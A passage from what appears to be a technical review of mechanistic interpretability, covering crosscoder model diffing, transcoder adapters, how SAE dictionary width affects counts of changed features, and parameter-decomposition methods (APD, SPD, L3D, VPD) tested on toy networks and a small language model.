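The penalty can also make a shared concept look new if the concept is merely weaker in the base model. Shrinking dⱼ_base to zero may then reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues found the factor by which each supposedly new latent must be scaled to best explain the base model's activations, and divided it by the same factor for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it. They applied this test separately to the reconstructed part of the activations and to the remaining error. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the older kind of crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" latents failed this test.

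To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses two of those places instead of one, and nothing pushes short directions to zero. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test. They included latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of harmful request.

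Minder and colleagues then added latents' chat directions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much the added directions narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. Over the first nine tokens they tested in each answer, the more chat-specific half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. All the latents together closed 78%.

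Over full answers, using all the latents closed only 59% of the gap, while using the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A count of changed latents can therefore leave out much of the behavioural change. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs.

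### Feature changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, so one might expect it to change fewer features too. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems and used crosscoders to compare the results. Most latents were about equally important in the base and fine-tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few.

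The difference is consistent with the weight counts, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many weights changed. Wu and colleagues report update sparsity for models trained with reinforcement learning, but alongside the activations of neurons rather than SAE latents. Neither study tests whether models with sparser updates also have fewer changed features.

The crosscoders also used the older penalty, so some of the apparently new latents are probably shared. That may not by itself explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because the same penalty applied to both. A simpler explanation is that the supervised runs may have changed the models more in every respect, since they had a learning rate 50 times as high and trained on solutions written by another model.

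Shi and colleagues also identified 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that seemed to carry the benefits of mathematical training over to other subjects. On questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, zeroing these latents in the trained model lowered its score by 14 to 46 percentage points, and strengthening them in the base model raised its score by 12 to 56 points.

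The choice of questions makes these effects hard to interpret. The trained model starts at 100% and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only move their scores in the expected directions. On PIQA, which has two possible answers per question, strengthening the latents raised the base model's score to 28% and 33%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Shi and colleagues report no control with other latents, so it is unclear how much of the effect would come from any disturbance to the model.

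### One to three latents after narrow training

Ordinary crosscoders can miss the effect of narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and training fills those places with common features that help to reconstruct both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a loss that only these latents can reduce:

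‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) z‖²

Here z contains only the reserved latents. The training text included answers written by the two models, which brings out the differences between them.

They tested ten models with known fine-tuned behaviours, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. For each, they examined the three latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. In all ten, adding or subtracting at least one of these directions affected the behaviour. With the best earlier crosscoder, this worked in six. In a model trained to prefer cats, the effect was weak unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

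These results suggest that a narrow behaviour can depend on very few directions, but the count of "one to three" is partly due to the search, which looked closely at only three. Kassem and colleagues report that latents with less extreme length ratios had no effect on behaviour, but they didn't test whether many weak latents together would affect it.

The directions also worked in the base model. One fine-tuned model had learned from false documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the direction to its activations. The base model could therefore already respond to the latent's direction. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses that direction without creating the later computation that responds to it.

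To check for false discoveries, they compared two identical copies of a model. All the reserved latents had nearly equal lengths in both copies, with ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This test is easy because identical models have no differences to explain. Adding random noise to one copy's weights would have made it harder.

### Transcoder adapters

The methods so far compare activations, which accumulate the effects of every earlier layer. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead modelled the change in what each MLP layer computes. They kept the base model's MLP and trained a second, sparse network beside it, so that

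MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

T(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(vᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

Like a rank-one update, each latent measures how much the input overlaps with a direction vᵢ and adds a multiple of a direction uᵢ to the output. But a latent can also have a negative constant bᵢ, which keeps it at zero when the overlap is small.

Hu and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Their adapters had 8,192 latents in each of 28 layers. In the sparsest adapters, an average of 0.1 latents per layer were active at each token, or about three in the whole model.

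| Model | Top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, with 10 active latents per layer | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs retrained directly | 8.5% |

A few latents can reproduce much of the change in the MLPs at any one token, but the change across all text is much broader. Hu and colleagues studied an adapter with 1.4 active latents per layer and used a language model to classify a sample from its 229,376 latents. The model classified only 8.6% of the sample as concerning reasoning behaviour, compared with 37% for technical subjects and 48% for general language.

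They traced one behaviour, writing hesitation words such as "wait", to 5,623 latents. Most of these directly promote such words, and the other 811 respond to the formatting of the prompt. Removing all 5,623 reduced uses of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the answers, without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. Removing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect.

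Removing latents that promote "wait" predictably makes the word rarer, so the reverse experiment is more informative. Hu and colleagues started from the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, which almost never writes "wait". Adding only the hesitation latents raised the rate to 1.5, adding only the formatting latents raised it to 0.2, and adding both raised it to 8.2. The two groups evidently work together, so scoring each latent alone would underestimate their importance.

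This is good evidence that the 5,623 latents carry the behaviour within the adapter. Subtracting half of their output from the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. But the adapter was trained to imitate the change, and it covers only the MLPs. The changes in attention alone were not enough to produce the reasoning behaviour, but they may be necessary for it.

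### The count depends on the dictionary

The number of changed latents depends on how finely the dictionary divides the model's features. A small dictionary might have one latent for all the days of the week, while a larger one has a latent for each day, an effect called feature splitting. If fine-tuning strengthens the representation of every day equally, it changes one latent out of 16,384 in the first dictionary and seven out of 262,144 in the second. The count rises sevenfold, but the share of latents that changed falls by more than half. Neither dictionary is necessarily wrong, because "day of the week" and "Monday" are both reasonable features. Some researchers claim that decomposing the weights instead avoids this problem.

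Chopra repeated his analysis with three dictionary widths, without changing the fine-tuned model. In layer 22 of the tool-calling model, the share of switched latents classified as unrelated to any assistant ability fell from 42.5% with 16,384 latents to 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144. He suggests that a small dictionary combines unrelated concepts in one latent, so a change to one concept appears to disrupt the others.

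Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different dictionaries if their training starts from different random values. This matters for studies that train a new SAE after fine-tuning and look for latents that the old one lacks. Prasanth K (2026) did this with Gemma 2 9B in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. He trained LoRA adapters on general instructions, subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's, and trained new SAEs on the differences.

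For each new latent, he found the most similar direction in the base dictionary. The median of these best similarities was about 0.066, which is also the typical best similarity among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions. He concluded that the adapters use largely separate features, but he took the value for random directions to be about zero, which is the average for a single random pair rather than for the best match.

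So the typical new latent resembles the base dictionary no more than a random direction would. Its feature may be new, but we would see the same result if most of the new latents had hardly moved from their random starting values. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help, but Prasanth K acknowledges that he lacks this comparison. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on his test prompts.

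His other main result has a similar problem. When he passed the differences through the base model's SAE, the reconstruction error was larger than the differences. But that SAE was trained on whole activations, so its thresholds and constants suit whole activations rather than differences. Encoding a difference also gives a different result from encoding both activations and subtracting.

A fixed SAE could still miscount changed features. If fine-tuning did create a direction that the base dictionary lacks, the SAE would have to represent it with existing latents. A single new feature could then appear as small changes in many latents, or go undetected because it is too weak to push any of them above their thresholds.

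### What interventions can establish

Researchers who use SAEs can reply that a latent is useful if it has predictable effects, even if another dictionary would divide the features differently. Liu and Deng tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026). They selected latents whose output directions point towards a group of related words, such as "frozen" and "freezer". They set each latent to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the word most associated with that latent. As a control, they removed an equally large contribution from another latent active at the same token.

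The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in score was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The test favours the selected latents because it measures the word that each one points to, and only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 met the criterion. Still, the result shows that these latents affect the score as well as labelling the text that activates them.

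Zhang and colleagues also used the latents that changed in response to worked solutions to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect most. For the Qwen model, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual changes in accuracy. Comparing raw activations before and after fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.61, even though that comparison used the fine-tuned model. But Zhang and colleagues selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate correlations.

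Some findings also hold when the dictionary changes. Kassem and colleagues obtained comparable results with a dictionary more than six times as large. An intervention can thus show that a particular direction matters for a behaviour, and different dictionaries may lead to similar directions, but the intervention doesn't establish a correct number of changed features.

Using the same dictionary for several models makes their counts easier to compare, but the comparison can still depend on the dictionary's width. With Chopra's smallest dictionary, the share of unrelated latents in layer 22 was 37% after training on GSM8K and 30% after training on MultiNLI. With his largest dictionary, the order reversed: the share was 15% for GSM8K and 30% for MultiNLI.

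## Splitting weights into components in toy models

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations, to try to avoid the dependence on a dictionary's size. It treats all the weights as one vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same dimension, called parameter components. Each component should capture one mechanism, or step in the network's computation. A component can involve a single weight or every weight in several layers, so the method doesn't favour the coordinate basis.

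There are infinitely many ways to write a network's weight vector as a sum. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) narrows them down with three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness). The network must need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality). Each component must have low-rank matrices and span few layers (simplicity). For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change the output only on inputs that use this fact.

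### Four dense components in a sparse matrix

A small example shows how such components differ from single weights. A layer has four inputs and two neurons, with weights 0 0 2 0 in the first row and 0 0 0 2 in the second. Its input features are the four perpendicular directions h₁ to h₄ from the 4 × 4 example. The layer maps each feature hᵢ to an output uᵢ. The matrix uᵢhᵢᵀ also maps hᵢ to uᵢ, but it maps the other three features to zero.

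| Feature | Output | Component uᵢhᵢᵀ, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | (1, 1) | ½ ½ ½ ½ / ½ ½ ½ ½ |
| h₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | (1, −1) | ½ −½ ½ −½ / −½ ½ −½ ½ |
| h₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | (−1, −1) | −½ −½ ½ ½ / −½ −½ ½ ½ |
| h₄ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | (−1, 1) | −½ ½ ½ −½ / ½ −½ −½ ½ |

Each of the four components uses all eight weights, but they add up to a matrix with only two nonzero weights. When only one feature is present, its component gives the exact output. The other three can be removed without changing the output, because the features are perpendicular. Splitting the matrix into its two nonzero weights would work less well, since every feature needs both.

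The matrix has rank two, so its singular value decomposition has at most two terms. But the layer represents four features in two dimensions, as two opposite pairs, so having one component per feature requires four components. A method meant to handle superposition must therefore allow more components than the rank of the matrix.

Suppose fine-tuning removes the layer's response to h₁ and leaves the other three unchanged. The update is −u₁h₁ᵀ, which changes all eight weights by ½ and removes exactly one component. Setting one of the two nonzero weights to zero would be a much sparser update, but it would stop a neuron from responding to any of the four features.

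The division also depends on the inputs. If all four features were present on every input, the network would need all four components every time, and it would be simpler to treat the matrix as one component of rank two.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues turned the three requirements into a training procedure, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It leaves the original weights θ* fixed and trains C components P₁ to P_C. For each input x, it first estimates how much the output would change without each component:

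A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x)·P_c)² )

Here fₒ is one of the network's d outputs and ∇fₒ is its gradient with respect to the weights. APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions A_c, adds them up to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), and runs the network again with those weights. Like the BatchTopK crosscoders, it fixes the number kept per batch, not per input.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

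- faithfulness: the squared difference between θ* and P₁ + … + P_C
- minimality: the difference between the outputs of the network with weights θ* and with weights κ(x)
- simplicity: Σ|λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the kept components' matrices, with p below 1

The last loss favours low rank. With p = ½, it is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and 1.68 for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm but singular values 0.71 and 0.71.

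Braun and colleagues justify these losses by the number of bits needed to describe what the network does on an input. Each active component requires log₂C bits to identify it, plus α bits for each unit of rank. Two rank-one components that are always active together take fewer bits to describe as a single rank-two component, which needs only one identifier.

If two components are only sometimes active together, α determines whether merging them saves bits. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so an identifier takes 10 bits, and two rank-one components are each active on 10% of inputs. With α = 10, merging them saves bits if each is active on more than two thirds of the inputs that activate the other. With α = 1, the threshold is one sixth. At α = 0 the whole network becomes one component, and for very large α every component has rank one. So α controls how finely the method divides the network,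 much as dictionary width does for an SAE, although the components must add up to the same weights whatever α is.

Braun and colleagues also point out a loophole in the requirements. Nine of the components could be networks trained separately, each to do one of the original network's tasks, and a tenth could be the original weights minus the sum of those nine. The ten would add up to the original weights, and one would be enough for any task, but they need not have anything to do with how the original network works. A stricter condition rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same when the unneeded components are removed in any combination and by any fraction. Removing half of the tenth component would change the output, because the tenth would no longer fully cancel the other nine. There are far too many combinations to check them all, so APD relies on the attributions instead.

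### Three toy experiments

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of small network for which they thought they knew the right answer.

| Network | Size | Expected components | What APD found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | One per feature | One per feature, about 7% to 11% too small |
| Compressed computation | 100 functions, 50 neurons | One per function | One per function, but some also partly covered a second |
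| Functions spread across layers | 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | One per function, spanning both layers | Similar, but more components covered two functions |

In the toy model of superposition, each feature has its own column of the weight matrix, so the expected components are the columns. APD's components had average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 with these columns in the two versions. This is an easy test in one respect, because no two columns share a weight. A method that could only sort individual weights into groups could have found the same components.

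The second network is harder to divide. For each of 100 rarely active inputs xᵢ, it must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The inputs lie along random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The stream already carries the xᵢ, so the neurons only need to compute the ReLU terms, but there are 50 neurons for 100 ReLU functions. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. A component that reads one random direction uses about 1,000 weights for every neuron it feeds, and all the components share these weights.

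The components were tested by removing half of them at random. The error rose sharply when the removed half included the components for the active inputs. Otherwise, the output usually changed little, and the exceptions came from components that partly covered a second function.

In both of these networks, the expected answer is an interpretation of what training produced. Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand in which four groups of 10 neurons computed four different functions, so they knew the correct division for certain. APD recovered this division only approximately, and some weights ended up in the wrong component. The published example was the best of many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results.

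APD has three main faults. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the 130 components used for compressed computation take 130 times the memory. The result also depends heavily on how many components APD keeps. On average, about one of the 100 inputs was active at a time, but Braun and colleagues kept 1.28 components per input so that batches with many active inputs would have enough. Most other batches then had spare components, and some functions ended up spread over several components. Finally, APD relies on gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, its gradient can be close to zero even though removing a component would change the output a lot.

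### Learned importance and random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these faults with a method known as SPD. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

and again allows more of them than the rank of W. For the 50 × 1,000 input matrix of the compressed computation network, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. Subcomponents that are always active together can later form a larger component.

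Instead of keeping a fixed number, SPD learns a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A small network predicts it from v_c·a, where a is the activation that the matrix receives. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, one with importance 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can lose any amount. The network with these randomly weakened subcomponents must give the same output as the original. Another loss, Σ|g_c(x)|ᵖ, pushes every importance towards zero, so an importance should stay high only if weakening that subcomponent would change the output. SPD keeps the faithfulness loss and adds a version of the output loss computed with subcomponents weakened in only one layer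 at a time, which makes training less noisy.

This comes closer to the stricter condition. In the example with nine separate networks, random strengths would almost never preserve the cancellation, so the false solution would produce large errors. Random sampling still tests only some of the combinations. A later method searches for the most damaging ones.

On the toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and, on average, between 99% and 101% of their true size. The result held across random seeds, and SPD needed less tuning than APD.

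### Which matrices split into features

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. They inserted an identity matrix, which changes nothing, into the middle of the model with five features in two dimensions. With 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used five for the weights that read the features and two for the identity matrix. An SAE or transcoder with a large enough dictionary could have given each of the five features its own latent there.

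The two subcomponents of the identity matrix have no individual meaning because other pairs of directions add up to the same matrix, as with rank-two updates. The other matrix doesn't have this ambiguity because different inputs need different subcomponents.

The identity matrix does not split into five components that can be used separately. If f₁ to f₅ are the directions of the pentagon, the identity equals ⅖(f₁f₁ᵀ + … + f₅f₅ᵀ). When only the first feature is present, its own term supplies two fifths of the output and the other terms supply the rest, because their directions overlap with f₁, so no term can be removed without changing the output. In general, a matrix can split into one piece per feature if each piece can give zero output for the other features, which requires linearly independent feature directions, or if a later ReLU removes the unwanted output.

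The same reasoning probably explains an unexpected result for compressed computation. SPD split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, but split their output weight matrix into 50 subcomponents, which were active together and so formed a single component of rank 50. The 100 input directions can be independent in 1,000 dimensions, but the outputs of the 100 functions share 50 dimensions, and no ReLU follows to remove the interference.

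APD had also divided the second matrix into 100 components, which Braun and colleagues took to be correct. Bushnaq and colleagues now attribute that division to a poor choice of how many components to keep. The supposedly known answer was therefore wrong for half of the weights, and comparing APD's components with it had not exposed the mistake.

The number of subcomponents SPD finds also depends on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too low, several subcomponents of the first matrix were active for the same function. When it was too high, the second matrix broke into roughly one subcomponent per function and the importances fell well below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognize the right penalty because they had an expected answer for the first matrix, and because bad penalties also raised the output error. For models without an expected answer, they suggest inserting a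 known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and checking that SPD recovers it.

The one-layer network also had exactly 100 subcomponents available per matrix, so SPD could not have found more than 100 functions. The deeper networks test the number of components better because they had more subcomponents available than functions. SPD again found one component per function in the two-layer network, with 400 subcomponents available. In a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, it found 102 components, with up to 500 subcomponents available. The components spanned all the layers in both networks, but the results varied with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues also grouped the subcomponents by hand, using their knowledge of the functions.

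### Decomposing gradients

If the aim is only to find directions of weight change that affect some inputs and not others, the parameter components do not have to add up to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, used gradients to look for such directions. For each input, their method, L3D, computes how a small change in the weights would move the output towards or away from the output for another, randomly chosen input. This gives a gradient G for each pair. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions and approximately rebuilds each G from a few of them. It measures the error as ‖G − Ĝ‖/‖G‖, where Ĝ is the rebuilt gradient.

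In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, with an error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are active. They point out that each weight in this model belongs to only one feature, which they think unlikely in real networks. They therefore used a second model in which the mechanisms shared weights. It had to output 10 different weighted sums of its 10 inputs through a hidden layer of five. L3D still found one direction for each input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients calculated from these directions agreed closely with the true coefficients of the sums (r² = 0.92).

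A third model had 30 inputs that were active in groups of five. L3D had eight directions available and used six, one per group. Each group should need a rank-five component, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well, so a good reconstruction does not establish a mechanism's rank.

The hardest model squared each of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D again separated the inputs, but the error was 32%, probably in part because it could use only half a direction per input on average. Changing the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, though a large enough change also began to affect other outputs, as expected from a method based on gradients.

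L3D's directions also have no natural sign or size, so they don't show how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism. They may be better suited to describing changes to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model only along directions chosen for a particular behaviour. This would directly test a localization claim, but they did not try it.

### A small transformer

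Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a transformer, the importance of a subcomponent at one token can depend on other tokens. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for "manager" than the first. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer to the network that predicts causal importance.

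They tested this on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. The model reads a sequence in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and must predict the token that followed its first appearance. The first layer has to mark the token after the special one, and the second has to find the marked token and copy it. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head.

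SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. It used one in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices, and 11 in the second layer's value matrix. These were active mainly at the expected tokens. Christensen and Smith think the last matrix needs more because it must carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, with a divergence of about 0.0001. Its first-layer attention pattern was much less similar, with a divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The decomposition therefore identifies the expected two steps but doesn't fully reproduce how the original model performs the first.

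Using few examples creates a more serious problem. The parts of the weights that those examples don't need can hold new mechanisms that produce the right output, while other subcomponents cancel them out so that the total stays the same. Christensen and Smith often found extra subcomponents active in the last layer, which allowed the earlier layers to have none active. They countered this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so that any new mechanisms had to work alongside the original weights. They used this version to look for two facts about athletes in GPT-2.

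### Doubts about compressed computation

Braun and colleagues chose the term "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether their network computed in superposition, that is, whether it used sparse activity to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) concluded that it probably did not.

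The evidence for superposition had been the network's low error. The trained network had an average squared error of about 0.06 per active input, whereas a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The 1/12 is half of 1/6, the average of ReLU(x)² when x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, because half of the functions are missing.

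Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the residual stream. Training also makes the neurons correct interference between the random input directions, so their target is actually ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M comes from the overlaps between those directions. When M was zero, the trained network no longer beat 0.083. For small M, the error fell almost linearly as M grew. A network trained with M and then trained further without it lost its advantage at once. The directions that the neurons read from and wrote to also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M.

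SPD's subcomponents may still describe this network accurately, since they closely match how strongly each neuron contributes to each output. But the network is no longer good evidence that parameter decomposition can separate computations in superposition. "One function per component" also leaves out how the network corrects overlaps between inputs, which is the source of its advantage.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the task to work as Braun and colleagues had intended. They removed the residual connection, and with it M, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. An error of 1 on one output and errors of 0.316 on ten outputs have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.1 respectively. Training on the fourth power therefore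 favours computing every function fairly well over computing half of them perfectly.

The resulting network handles all 100 functions about equally well. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the best linear way to undo it. A simplified network with the same sets and only three adjustable parameters has 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while a network that ignores half the functions has about 28 times as much. When the researchers moved one input's activations to another input's set of neurons, the output corresponding to the new set became the strongest in every case.

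Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained this network with and without random input directions and found the same solution. Each input has its own column in the first matrix, with five to seven large weights, when the directions are not random, but random directions spread the mechanism for one input over 5,000 to 7,000 weights of the 50 × 1,000 matrix, most of which it shares with other mechanisms. A correct decomposition should find one component per input in that matrix in both cases. They plan to use the network to test APD and SPD.

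## Parameter components in a small language model

Researchers mostly knew which components to expect in the toy networks, but a language model has no known set of components to check a decomposition against. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances, with one importance for each subcomponent at each token. Any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original matrix goes into a remainder, which VPD treats as unimportant and trains to be small.

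VPD makes two main additions. It tests the unimportant subcomponents by removing them in the most damaging way as well as at random, and it penalizes subcomponents that the model needs often.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

In the earlier loophole, nine separately trained networks passed for components. Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme version of it to explain why combinations matter. In this version, every text in the data gets its own made-up component, which counts as important only on that text, and a remainder accounts for the difference from the original weights. The result is just a lookup table of the data, which one could build without looking inside the model and which would fail on a new text.

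The problem arises even in a neuron with two inputs and weights (1, 1). Suppose the data contain only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output should always be 1.

| Components kept | Weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, made up for (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| B, made up for (0, 1) | (7, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| A, B and the remainder (−7, −5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | (8, 6) | 8 | 6 |
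| A and the remainder | (−6, 0) | −6 | 0 |

On the input (1, 0), only A is supposed to matter. Removing B and the remainder together leaves the output at 1, so a test that only removes all unneeded components together would accept this decomposition. Removing only one of the two changes the output to 8 or −6. Splitting the neuron into the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes whether the unneeded components are removed together or separately.

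The stricter condition also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together must still give the right output on both.

SPD's random strengths would reveal an error as large as the one in the table, but they can miss errors that appear only at a particular combination of strengths. Suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 0.1. At random strengths between 0 and 1, their combined effect is typically about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that removes the 50 negative ones and keeps the rest shifts the output by 5.

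VPD therefore adjusts the strengths by gradient ascent to increase the divergence between the weakened model's predictions and the original's. It makes three such adjustments per training step and carries the strengths over from one batch of text to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this adversarial adjustment, they could find supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the predictions worse than random.

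However, a perfect adversary would be too strict. In superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little interference, and the 100 subcomponents above could be this kind of harmless noise. An adversary that could sort the noise by sign on every input would reject decompositions that seem reasonable. For evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same strengths for all texts in a batch, so it can only find faults that recur across them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

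### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one subcomponent can still do several things. If two functions read different directions v₁ and v₂ but write the same direction u, their sum is

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank one. SPD has no reason to separate them if the model never needs both at the same token, because its penalty on importance is the same either way.

VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is used. If every importance is 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to the sum of s log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents, where s is the number of tokens in a batch for which a subcomponent is important. Suppose the model needs each of the two functions at 500 tokens. The sum is 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970, if one subcomponent performs both functions, and 2 × 500 × log₂ 501, or about 8,970, if each has its own subcomponent.

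The penalty does not always work. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent served two unrelated functions, one when the input overlapped positively with its read direction and one when the overlap was negative. Such a subcomponent writes u in one case and −u in the other, and rescaling it would change both functions.

### Ten thousand subcomponents

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers and a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Excluding the token embeddings, it has 28 million weights in 24 matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

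The number of subcomponents varies widely between layers. Layer 1 (the second, since numbering starts at 0) used 848 and needed 19 per token, while layer 3 used 3,472 and needed 92. Many subcomponents have a recognizable role, such as one in layer 1 that responds to "and", "or" and "but". When a language model had to spot the odd one out among example texts, subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, once importances below 0.1 were excluded.

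The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which makes it much larger than the model it describes. Its size is a reason for caution, because the choice of subcomponents can carry information about the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily train the important subcomponents to give almost perfect predictions on their own, but that this wouldn't show that the subcomponents had captured the model's computation. The adversary makes it harder to get accurate predictions without capturing that computation.

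In the earlier SAE experiments, the count of changed features depended on dictionary size. To test for the same problem, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

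This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents isn't simply determined by the space available. It still depends on the penalty weights researchers choose. For example, if the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, each mixing more functions.

VPD may find different subcomponents each time, even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. When matched separately, the directions reached 0.52 and 0.48, still below the 0.81 reached by per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way.

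The low agreement also weakens another test of feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small VPD run. But if subcomponents from different runs seldom match at all, few will have more than one match.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a localization claim that names a subcomponent would be true relative to one decomposition, and a second run might divide the same function differently.

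### What the unimportant parts still do

If the important subcomponents carried the whole computation, the model would predict text equally well without the others. It does noticeably worse:

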